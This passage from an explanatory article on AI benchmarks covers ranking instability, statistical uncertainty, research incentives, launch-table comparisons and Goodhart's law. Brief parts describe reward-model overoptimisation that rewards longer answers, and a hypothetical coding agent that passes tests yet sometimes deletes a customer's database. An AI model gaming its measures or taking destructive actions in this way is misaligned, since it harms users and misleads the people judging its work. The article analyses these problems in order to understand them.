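Zhang and Hardt then measured the problem in seven cardinal benchmarks and eleven ordinal ones. The cardinal benchmarks include GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Ten of the ordinal benchmarks come from HELM and HEIM, a related suite for image generators.

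Their measure of diversity is how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models:

diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m))

A model's rank total is the sum of its ranks over all n tasks, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Diversity is 0 when the tasks agree, because the totals are far apart, and near 1 when the rankings look random, because the totals are close together. In the nine-task example with three models, the rank totals are 17, 17 and 20, so S is 6 and diversity is 0.96.

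Sensitivity is the most the final ranking can change in response to changes that should be irrelevant. For the ordinal benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt ranked only the top fifth of the models, then searched for the set of weaker models that would change that order most when added. For the cardinal benchmarks, they replaced part of a task's answer key with random answers. This should leave the models in the same order on that task, but it brings their scores closer together, so the task has less influence on the average.

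The more diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive. The share of model pairs that swapped places had a correlation with diversity of 0.96 among cardinal benchmarks and 0.61 among ordinal ones. On SuperGLUE, which had a diversity of 0.13, the worst changes reversed 12% of pairs. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had a diversity of 0.82, they reversed 54%, and one model moved 86% of the length of the ranking. No real benchmark had a better trade-off between diversity and sensitivity than the straight line between two artificial benchmarks, one that repeated a single task 100 times and one with random scores.

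These are worst cases, and some of the changes are hard to call irrelevant. The search could randomise 99% or more of a task's answer key, which is equivalent to cutting the task's weight to a hundredth or less. The cardinal results are therefore better evidence that rankings depend on weights than that trivial errors change them. But 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard still swapped order when at least half of each answer key had to stay intact.

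In more than half of the ordinal benchmarks, at least one model moved at least half of the possible distance. For HEIM, half of the distance is only two places, because the top fifth contains about five models.

### When the rankings have a pattern

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) argues that real benchmarks may produce only well-behaved combinations. Its rankings come from metrics instead of tasks. For each MMLU subject, it ranks the models separately by measures such as accuracy, running time and answer length.

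In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. The study found such a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, counting a subject if any three of six metrics produced a cycle among any three models. It also ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, which gives the same order as the mean win rate. Adding one more model reversed the order of at least one existing pair in 44 subjects.

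The best-known condition that prevents cycles is single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be lined up so that each metric ranks one model first and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. In the subject of human aging, the line runs from GPT-4-1106-Preview through GPT-4-0613 to GPT-3.5. Accuracy ranks the first model highest, length the second and time the third. The middle model is never last, and it beats each of the others by two metrics to one. A cycle among three models requires each of them to come last on some metric, as happened in formal logic. If rankings are single-peaked and the number of metrics is odd, the majority method is guaranteed to give a consistent order, and adding a model can't reverse the order of two existing ones.

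Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. In 40.9% of them, the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects. In 46.5%, the rankings met at least one of three such conditions throughout. The other two conditions are that every set of models splits into groups that all metrics place in the same order or its exact reverse, and that no two metrics disagree about more than one pair. Results for single subjects depended heavily on the choice of metrics:

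| Three metrics | Single-peaked | Majority gives a consistent order |
|---|---|---|
| All measure accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two measure accuracy, one measures efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One measures accuracy, two measure efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The four accuracy metrics unsurprisingly agree, since they differ mainly in how much extra text or odd formatting they allow. This supports Zhang and Hardt's finding that stability is easiest to achieve when the measures being combined give similar rankings. But disagreement doesn't always make the order unstable. When accuracy, time and length each ranked a different system first, about a third of the rankings still met one of the conditions.

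Most of the combinations had only three to five models. With nine models and three metrics, the share of single-peaked rankings fell to 22.6%, but the majority still gave a consistent order in 80% of cases. The conditions were also rarer in two collections of tests for older kinds of machine learning. In PMLB, 7 of 63 datasets were single-peaked, and the majority gave a consistent order on 51. In OpenML, none of the 80 datasets were single-peaked, but the majority gave a consistent order on 40.

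The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking the majority results directly when the conditions fail. If there is no consistent order, one model may still beat all the others, as happened on another 21 OpenML datasets. If none does, an organiser can publish a shortlist in which each model beats every model outside it.

### What a one-place lead shows

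A reader needs to know whether a one-place lead would hold on a different sample of tasks or votes before concluding that the higher-ranked system is better.

Xu and colleagues tested how stable the ranking is on SWE-bench Verified. They drew 268 tasks at random from the 500, with repeats allowed, and re-ranked all the entries, 5,000 times. The joint leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third entry came first in 26.4%. Thirteen of the 173 entries belonged to a top group whose order the test couldn't determine. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks they examined had no single clear leader.

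The top score is also likely to be too high. When many entries are close, the one that comes first usually owes its place partly to luck, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Xu and colleagues estimate that this added 0.9 percentage points to the leaders' 79.2%. The record on this test rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of the rises were smaller than that. A single gain that small is weak evidence that the new leader is better than the old one, though several can add up to real progress. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. The estimates also leave out the variation that comes from running the same model again.

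The stability of the order also depends on how far the reader wants to generalise. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 models on MMLU with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. Every model had a clear rank on this fixed set of questions, but when they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of all the subjects someone might ask about, the ranks overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth. They also point out that with enough data, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. One remedy is to decide in advance which gaps matter, for example by treating models within two percentage points as equivalent.

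Arena publishes a raw rank and a rank spread to address sampling error. The raw rank is a model's place when Arena sorts by score, and the rank spread runs from the best to the worst place that the confidence intervals allow. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* gives ratings for ten models, calculated from votes released in July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro was first with 1,124, and its place was secure because its interval lay entirely above all the others. OpenAI's o3 was fourth with 1,079, but its spread among these ten ran from second to ninth.

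Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can hide a real difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in tenth place, had a best possible rank of sixth, so by this rule it tied with o3. Yet o3's score interval began at 1,073, above the 1,067 where Flash's ended. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares models more directly, by checking whether the confidence interval for the difference between their scores includes zero. If it does, the order of the two models is uncertain.

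A model's lead can depend on a few votes even when a leaderboard has collected tens of thousands. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes for those that most affected the ranking. Removing two of them swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each vote, the second-placed model had lost to a far weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th. The Bradley-Terry formula assigns such a defeat a very low probability, so each one lowers the loser's rating sharply.

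Huang and colleagues chose those two votes deliberately, and removing two at random would almost never change the leader. But if removing two of 57,477 votes can change it, the top two models are practically tied. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

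## How do published scores steer research and design?

A higher score can help a system's developers win a grant, publish a paper or sell a product, even when the lead is too small to show which system is better. Developers therefore design systems with the score in mind, and many check it throughout development to decide which changes to keep.

### From grant contests to hourly tests

Until the 1980s, DARPA gave leading AI researchers large grants with few conditions. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes programme managers who lacked the expertise to assess the work they funded, and so watched for signs of nervousness when researchers presented it. Many of the promised advances never came, and funding dried up in what researchers call an AI winter.

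In 1985, the programme manager Allen Sears proposed awarding grants by contest. Researchers would run their systems on unseen data, the most accurate system would win the money, and all entrants would have to share their methods. Another programme manager, Charles Wayne, organised the first contest in 1987, which scored systems on how many words they got right when turning recorded speech into text. A statistical system from the company BBN, trained to find patterns in data, narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won easily. Word accuracy was a crude measure that ignored meaning, but the results settled a dispute that had gone on for years.

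Accounts of this period disagree about the order of events. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), mainstream AI's poor result in 1987 helped bring on the winter. Koch and Peterson put the winter first. Church and Hestness do too in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (2019), and they credit Wayne's tests with restarting funding. Their order is more credible because Kenneth Church worked in the field at the time.

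The contests also changed how people worked between contests. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's *fairness and machine learning* (2021) quotes Church's recollection that researchers who had first objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Engineers call this hill climbing. They make a change, rerun the test and keep the change if the score rises, so the score influences many small design decisions before anyone publishes it. Lambert's *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026) argues that developers now have a clear but expensive way to raise scores, and that knowing which scores are worth raising is harder.

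### Publication

Evaluation sections were unusual in computational linguistics papers in the early 1990s but standard a decade later. Church and Hestness don't miss the earlier system, because reviewers gave high marks to papers from their own school of thought and low marks to the rest. But they worry that reviewers now reward good numbers more than insight.

Reviewers also influence which numbers authors report. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes two familiar complaints from reviewers, that authors didn't test their method on a particular dataset or that it didn't achieve the best score there. Dehghani and colleagues checked the most-cited papers on improving pretrained language models, those with more than 500 citations, and all of them used GLUE. This puts new kinds of methods at a disadvantage, because they must compete with older ones that many teams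 have already tuned for the same tests. Researchers who build on a leading model can copy its code and settings, and sometimes start from its trained weights.

The way a paper presents its results can also steer design. Early machine-learning papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that learned from little data looked good. Koch and Peterson report that tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced these curves. In such a table, a method that needs ten times as much data to reach the same accuracy looks just as good.

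### The case that competition drove progress

The best-known example is AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats this win as the widely accepted start of the shift to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Many researchers had been sceptical of such networks. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that changing their minds required a striking result on a test the field understood, and that without one the change might have come many years later or not at all. As in the speech contests, a shared test helped supporters of an unfashionable method win over its critics.

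Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on the science of benchmarking, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts the usual criticisms, including that benchmarks narrow research and invite gaming. Their success is puzzling because, under statistical theory, researchers should keep test data locked away, but in machine learning they put it on the internet and tested against it repeatedly.

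Dehghani and colleagues cite a result showing that someone who can see how i earlier models scored on N test items can use those scores to inflate the next model's accuracy by an amount that grows with √(i/N), without improving the model. Once there are far more attempts than test items, the theory no longer guarantees that a high score reflects a good model. CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images with 10,000 test items, appears in more than 15,000 papers, each of which may have involved many attempts.

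Models that did well on CIFAR-10 mostly did well on ImageNet too. Hardt concludes that benchmarks of that era produced dependable rankings, though not dependable accuracy figures. Developers could therefore compare designs on CIFAR-10, which takes less compute, and many did so before scaling up the best ones to ImageNet.

Hardt is less confident about benchmarks for language models. Nobody outside a company knows exactly what its model trained on, one ranking now has to cover many tasks, and people are running out of ways to test models that outperform them. Quanta Magazine reports that Hardt considers today's benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

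Koch and Peterson also credit benchmarking with much of the field's progress, which they say came largely because researchers let outside funders set the goals and accepted a narrow measure of success. The history is good evidence that shared tests helped the field recognise better methods. It can't show how much they sped up progress, because there is no history of machine learning without shared tests to compare it with, and datasets and computing power were growing at the same time. Koch and Peterson give that growth as the main reason deep learning took over.

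### Research gathers around a few datasets

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how far researchers converge on the same datasets. They used Papers With Code, a public catalogue that links papers to the datasets they use, and analysed 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition. Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

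G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of times papers on a task use dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average use. Koch and colleagues multiply the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The corrected value is 0 if papers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. Three datasets with 70, 20 and 10 uses would score 0.60, the median across tasks in 2020. The researchers estimated that concentration had risen by 0.113 since 2015, after allowing for the size and age of each task. The trend was weaker in language processing, where its direction depended on the statistical model.

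Many communities also relied on datasets made for other tasks. These accounted for 71.9% of dataset use in the median computer vision community, compared with 27.4% in language processing. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation used a dataset designed for it. Across the catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use, so a few universities and companies had a large influence on what counted as progress.

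These figures measure where researchers test their methods, which is only indirect evidence about the range of ideas they pursue. Koch and colleagues point out that some concentration is healthy, since results are easier to compare on a shared dataset and good datasets are expensive to build.

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), a later study, also found that use is uneven. Among datasets with first results in 2018, about a fifth appeared in as many papers as all the rest combined. The study doesn't show that the unevenness is still growing, and it isn't an independent check because it used the same catalogue.

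A stronger claim is that benchmarks reduced the variety of methods. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises Koch and Peterson's evidence that several approaches, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly around 2014, as deep learning boomed. Koch and Peterson partly blame benchmarks that measure only accuracy, because making a deep learning model bigger reliably raises its accuracy. But in the 1990s and 2000s, researchers competed on accuracy and still pursued many kinds of method, because scarce data and computing power kept all of them competitive. Benchmarks therefore seem to narrow research mainly when one approach keeps winning as resources grow.

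*Position* (2026) argues that the field should value ideas above small gains on leaderboards, although its evidence on this point comes from older studies. Church credits testing with ending one AI winter but now fears that it could cause another. In *Emerging Trends*, Church and Kordoni (2022) warn that chasing record scores could lead to unrealistic expectations and claims of superhuman performance.

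### The choice of tasks can decide the winner

Dehghani and colleagues tested how much a ranking depends on which tasks the organisers include. They took the scores of about 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE and recalculated the averages for each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. These sets produced six different winners and almost 60 different top-three rankings.

On Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs, the model with the best overall score didn't come first on any of five tasks. It won by doing well on most of them, which suits a user with varied needs but not one who cares about a single task.

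The name "lottery" slightly overstates the SuperGLUE result. The choice of tasks affected which of the strong models won, but about 50 weaker models never did.

A benchmark's choice of tasks could affect research more than it affects any one ranking, because researchers copy the models that win. Most GLUE tasks ask a model to compare two pieces of text, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Dehghani and colleagues argue that this favours transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, because they can relate every word in one text to every word in the other. A different but equally reasonable set of tasks might have encouraged work on other designs. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and rerunning a ranking with other tasks can't show what researchers would have built under different incentives.

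### Costs that a ranking leaves out

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, use economics to explain why the top model may be a poor choice for many users. Economists call the benefit that someone gets from a product its utility. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treat a leaderboard as if it were a customer and compare its preferences with those of a real user:

leaderboard's utility = f(rank)

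user's utility = g(accuracy, size, speed, energy use, robustness, …)

Suppose a simple program scores 78% on a task, an older neural network 81% and a very large model 92%. A small model that scored 85% could be the best choice for someone with a cheap computer. But it would come second on the leaderboard, where developers get no credit for making a model small. They also get no credit for a model that copes better with unusual inputs or treats different groups of people more fairly, unless the test data measure this.

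Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue from incentives and didn't measure how many useful models went unbuilt. They also acknowledge that developers have other reasons to cut costs. DistilBERT, for example, is 40% smaller and 60% faster than the model it imitates and keeps 97% of its language ability. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose that leaderboards require figures on cost, size and speed, so that users can rank models by their own priorities. Some publishers now do part of this. Artificial Analysis lists the cost per task alongside its Intelligence Index, although cost doesn't count towards the total.

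### Do researchers follow the rankings?

For *The Trust Paradox* (2026), Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed eight computer scientists about how they choose language models. Five were PhD students, two were postdoctoral researchers and one was a master's student. Three worked on language processing, two on human-computer interaction, two on systems and privacy, and one in another area. The team recruited them through the University of Waterloo and personal contacts.

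The study's main finding is that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide. One described a ranking as a way "to somehow limit my search space". However, five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and the researchers recorded only three as using them to filter models. Since the interviewers showed everyone examples of leaderboards, some of the distrust may be a first reaction rather than a settled view. The study is better evidence that some researchers use rankings as a first filter than that most do.

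Seven of the eight participants said they chose models mainly on recommendations from peers, and seven relied heavily on their own trials. Seven also wanted leaderboards to show costs, which fits Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's argument. All eight preferred leaderboards based on people's votes to those based on fixed tests.

Pressure to match the best published score came up only in language processing, where all three participants said that reviewers expected a comparison with the leading models. One said reviewers sometimes asked why a study hadn't used larger models, which university researchers often can't afford to run. The researchers in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no such pressure. With one to three people per field, these differences are only suggestive. Pressure to beat the leading models and concentration on a few datasets may also be separate problems,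 since Koch and colleagues found the weakest rise in concentration in language processing.

### Buyers and launch tables

Computer buyers faced a similar problem in the late 1980s, when many companies sold incompatible machines and each could publish results for the programs that suited its own. According to Church and Hestness, a group of engineers founded SPEC in 1988 to make the results comparable. Sellers ran the same broad set of programs and reported how much faster each one ran than on a reference machine. SPEC combined these speed-ups into one score with a geometric mean, so that long-running programs wouldn't dominate. Buyers could use the score to decide which machines deserved a closer look, then check the results for the programs that mattered to them. The score also gave manufacturers a reason to build machines that ran many kinds of program well.

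AI companies also use scores to promote their models. Hardt notes that chief executives quote their company's MMLU result in presentations to shareholders. Sadeghi and colleagues cite earlier research for the claim that companies often consult rankings when choosing a model, but their own interviews didn't cover corporate buyers. It is therefore unclear how much a higher score increases sales.

A buyer who relies on launch announcements may be comparing scores that aren't comparable. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, examined four announcements from the week to 5 September 2026, all of which reported scores on the coding benchmark DeepSWE. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 67.4%. Fable was 6.7 points behind GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, but five points ahead of it on the Intelligence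 Index that same month. The index covers more than coding, so both results could be right, but the DeepSWE scores also didn't come from one controlled experiment.

Each company tested its own model and took many of its rivals' scores from elsewhere. Google and Meta said so in their notes on methods. Google took one model's score from Anthropic's announcement earlier that week. OpenAI's table repeated whole rows of figures from Anthropic's, which Marie considers strong evidence of copying. Quoting a published score is reasonable if the test conditions match. But a company may spend weeks finding the best settings for its new model, then compare the result with an old score that a rival got at a lower effort setting.

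The same model can also have very different scores in different companies' tables:

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench | 19.6% | 46.7% |

On AutomationBench, both tables put Claude Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the scores in Meta's table are about twice those in the other. A reader who took one model's score from each table could easily get the order wrong. Marie suspects the gap comes from differences in the benchmark version, the scoring, the tools or the limits on time and computing.

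For an AI agent, many of these differences are in the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, manages its memory and controls when it retries or stops. In earlier work, a harness called SWE-agent raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without any change to the model. That is more than the eight points between the highest and lowest DeepSWE scores in the four announcements. If a company doesn't disclose its harness and settings, buyers can't tell how much of a lead comes from the model. Scores on a company's internal benchmarks are even harder to interpret, because outsiders can't run a rival model on the same tasks.

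## Why does a score lose its meaning when people optimise it?

Developers who design a system around a score assume that systems with higher scores tend to have more of the property it is meant to measure, because past systems did. Their efforts to raise the score can weaken that relationship. Goodhart's law, which started as a remark about central banks, describes this problem.

### From monetary policy to measurement

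In 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, gave a paper on monetary targeting, then a new doctrine, at a conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia. Past data linked the amount of money in circulation to the wider economy, so officials hoped to steer the economy by controlling that amount. Goodhart suggested that such a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, he considered this a throwaway remark.

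The Cambridge mathematician McIntyre (2000) quotes a reference book's explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets. A money supply target covers only the assets that officials define as money. If officials restrict those assets, banks can offer substitutes, and spending can keep growing while the official figure stays on target. The figure may still accurately count the assets it covers, but it no longer shows what officials wanted to know.

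The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the familiar wording in a 1997 article about audits of British universities, which built on work by Keith Hoskin: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her version is broader than Goodhart's remark because it applies to any measure. It is also more absolute, since Goodhart wrote only that patterns tend to collapse.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell made a similar claim at about the same time, arguably earlier. He argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". A note by the blogger alexwlchan, *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different*, explains that Goodhart's law is about the value of the measure, while Campbell's is about the social pressure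 and corruption the measure causes. Goodhart's law fits a benchmark whose scores no longer show which model is better, and Campbell's fits the case where researchers neglect whatever the benchmark leaves out.

### Selecting for noise

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a goal and its measure. The most basic one, which they call regressional Goodhart, needs no cheating. A score is partly error, so people who select high scores also select large errors:

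score = property + error

Suppose that the property and the error are independent, follow normal distributions and each have a variance of 1 (variance is a measure of spread). A system scores 3 above average. Its expected level of the property is

3 × var(property) / (var(property) + var(error)) = 3 × 1/2 = 1.5

An unusually high score generally reflects both a good system and random error in its favour. If system quality and error have equal variances, each accounts on average for half of the score's distance above the mean, so a system scoring 3 points above the mean has an expected quality 1.5 points above it. If gaming triples the variance of the error, that expected quality falls to 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 points above the mean.

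Gaming makes a score less meaningful because some developers do it more than others. If every developer gained exactly two points by gaming a benchmark, the average would rise by two points and each system would still be the same distance from it.

The calculation changes if the error depends on the property. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a more general multiplier for normal distributions,

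(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

in which a is the variance of the property, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance, which is negative if weaker systems tend to have larger errors. This could happen if developers with weaker systems game harder. With a = 1, b = 3 and c = −0.5, a score of 3 implies an expected level of 0.5 instead of 0.75. If c fell below −1, a higher score would predict a worse system.

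The winner's curse on SWE-bench Verified is an example of selection for noise. Developers can also exploit noise deliberately by entering many near-identical models and hoping that one scores well by chance. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) notes that they have less reason to do this when a leaderboard has many votes, because the scores are less noisy.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this is the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because a reader who knows the variances can use Bayes' rule to discount the score, which in the first example means halving it. But a reader who doesn't know that gaming has tripled the error variance will still halve the score and expect 1.5 from a system whose expected level is 0.75.

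### Going to extremes

In extremal Goodhart, unlike selection for noise, optimisation pushes scores into a range where the relationship between score and property is different. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built to measure. A formula that predicts storm damage from ordinary readings would then fail in the worst storms.

They distinguish two ways this can happen. Sometimes the relationship was always more complicated than people thought, but the simple version was accurate enough for ordinary scores. In other cases, such as the wind instrument, the relationship itself changes beyond some point.

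About a fifth of ImageNet's images are ambiguous, and they can illustrate such a change. Suppose each of them has two plausible labels, only one of which is marked correct, and a program gets one guess per image. A program that always recognises what is in the picture, but chooses at random between two plausible labels, would score 90%. Up to that point, a higher score can come from better recognition. To get from 90% to 95%, the program has to learn which plausible label is usually marked correct, which raises its benchmark score without making it better at recognising objects.

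*Embedded Agency* compares the difference between noise and extremal failures to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate than noise because the change can't be seen in ordinary results.

### Breaking the causal link

A measure can also track a goal without causing it, for example because both have the same cause. Raising the measure directly then does not advance the goal, a failure called causal Goodhart.

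*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length in chatbots. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so an automatic grader trained on past answers may learn to reward length. If developers then select the answers it scores highest, they get longer answers that are no more informative. The model would then rise on a leaderboard whose judge also rewards length, even though its answers were no better.

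Manheim and Garrabrant give a classroom example that also applies to benchmarks. Students who do well on one test tend to do well on another, partly because some students are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains the whole class in test-taking, this difference shrinks, and the scores on the two tests will probably be less closely correlated. Each score is then a worse predictor of the other, even though all the students may be better off.

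The same thing can happen without any mistake about cause and effect. A teacher who changes the grades knows that this teaches nobody anything.

### Other people respond

The mechanism closest to gaming is adversarial Goodhart, in which someone with different goals acts on the measure because they know how others will use it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the "cobra effect", named after a time when the authorities in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to kill for the money. Similarly, a developer might train a model on a benchmark's test questions to get a better rank.

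*Gaperon* (2025), a paper about a family of English-French language models, treats this decision as a game. A developer chooses how much benchmark data to include in training, from c = 0 (none) to c = 1 (the maximum). For any level above zero, the payoff is

m(c − c̄) − γ − αc − βp(c)

Here c̄ is the average contamination level that rivals choose, and m is how much a lead in contamination is worth. Three terms reduce the payoff: a fixed amount γ; αc, which grows with contamination and partly reflects damage to the model's general abilities; and a penalty β multiplied by the probability of detection, p(c).

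Suppose developers can choose only c = 0 or c = 1, m is 10, and the losses from full contamination total 6. If its rivals stay clean, a developer gains 4 by contaminating its model and nothing by staying clean. If its rivals all contaminate theirs, it loses 6 by contaminating and 10 by staying clean. Contamination is the better choice either way, so every developer contaminates, loses 6 and gains no advantage over the others. If the losses from contamination totalled more than 10, nobody would contaminate.

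A firm can also try to change the benchmark instead of its system. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models firms that divide their investment between genuine quality and benchmark-specific optimisation, and can also spend effort influencing a benchmark's weights. A firm benefits if the weights shift towards tasks it is already good at. Firms have more incentive to seek such a shift when more depends on the score and when the benchmark's design is easier to influence. The initial choice of tasks can have the same effect as changing the weights after publication.

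### What the score leaves out

In the cases so far, the score improved without any improvement in the property it is meant to measure. Chasing a score can also make a system worse, because it takes effort away from everything else.

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of jobs that involve several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the employer pays for results on the measured tasks, the worker shifts effort to them and neglects the others. For example, a teacher paid by pupils' test results has less reason to encourage curiosity. A fixed wage can therefore work better than a bonus.

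In a simple version for benchmarks, a team divides 10 units of effort between measured work, m, and unmeasured work, u. For a coding system, m could be passing automated tests and u writing code that other people can maintain. The score counts only m, but the true value is √(m × u), so the system needs both.

| Measured work, m | Unmeasured work, u | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 3.0 |
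| 3 | 7 | 3 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4.9 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.0 |

A team that moves from an even split to 9 and 1 raises its score from 5 to 9 and lowers the true value from 5 to 3. Moving the first unit lowers the true value by only 0.1, while moving the last one, from 9 to 10, lowers it by 3. A team could therefore optimise its score for some time before anyone notices a problem.

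In the top half of the table, by contrast, score and value rise together. A team that starts at 1 and 9 has neglected the measured work, so doing more of it raises both until the split is even. Someone who saw only such teams would conclude that the score was an excellent guide to value.

An index measures more than a single test does, but it still can't measure everything. It can indicate broad ability partly because its components have tended to rise together, along with many skills it leaves out. Until now, a model that was better at coding, science and exam questions was usually better at other things too. Targeting one component can break this link. Suppose an index averages ten equally weighted components. A model gains one point on the index whether it improves by one point on every component or by ten points on one component and not at all on the rest. The first improvement probably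 extends to skills outside the index, but the second may not extend beyond one test.

Combining measures reduces noise if their errors are independent. In the earlier example, a score of 3 on one test implied an expected level of 1.5. An average of 3 over nine such tests would imply 2.7, because the errors partly cancel and their variance falls to a ninth. But if one trick inflates all nine scores by the same amount, the errors don't cancel, and the expected level is still 1.5. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several measures could weaken Goodhart's law, but they leave open how to do it.

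### How large can the errors get?

In the example with normal distributions, a higher score always implied a higher expected level of the property, even after gaming had tripled the error variance. Whether this holds in general depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. Under a normal distribution, an error of more than 4 standard deviations is about 700 times rarer than one of more than 2. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, an error twice as large might be only about six times rarer.

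El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out what happens to the goal as people select ever higher values of the measure. If the goal and the error in measuring it are independent and normally distributed, the correlation between goal and measure among the top candidates falls towards zero, but very slowly. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential distribution, which has a somewhat thicker tail, the goal improves at first and then levels off, after which further optimisation neither improves nor worsens it. They call this a weak Goodhart's law.

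With power-law errors, selecting for higher scores improves the goal at first and then makes it worse, until the selected candidates are no better than ones picked at random. This is called a strong Goodhart's law. Suppose the property ranges from 0 to 1 and a system scores over 100. A perfect system needs an error above 99 to get that score, and the worst possible system needs one above 100. Under one such power law, errors above 100 are almost as common as errors above 99, so the perfect system is only about 2.5% more likely to score over 100. Such a score therefore gives almost no information about which system is better.

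As a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that if a measure and its goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. A leaderboard that picks one winner from 173 entries is even more selective, since it takes only about the top 0.6%.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user. The measure underestimated how addictive the content was but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. Of 100,000 candidate algorithms, the one that scored highest on the measure gave a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the truly best one. They acknowledge that such a simple example is not strong evidence about real systems.

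A benchmark can have enormous errors even if its scores can't exceed 100%, as most can't. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that a goal can have a long tail even when its measure doesn't. A very large error then means a good score combined with a terrible outcome. For example, a coding agent might pass nearly every test but, on rare occasions, delete a customer's database.

### The case for a limit on optimisation

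Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply these results to the training of general-purpose AI. They argue that what developers get will always differ from what they want. One reason is that training never fully achieves its objective, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and developers stop before finding the best solution. Another is that no formal objective fully captures what the developers intended.

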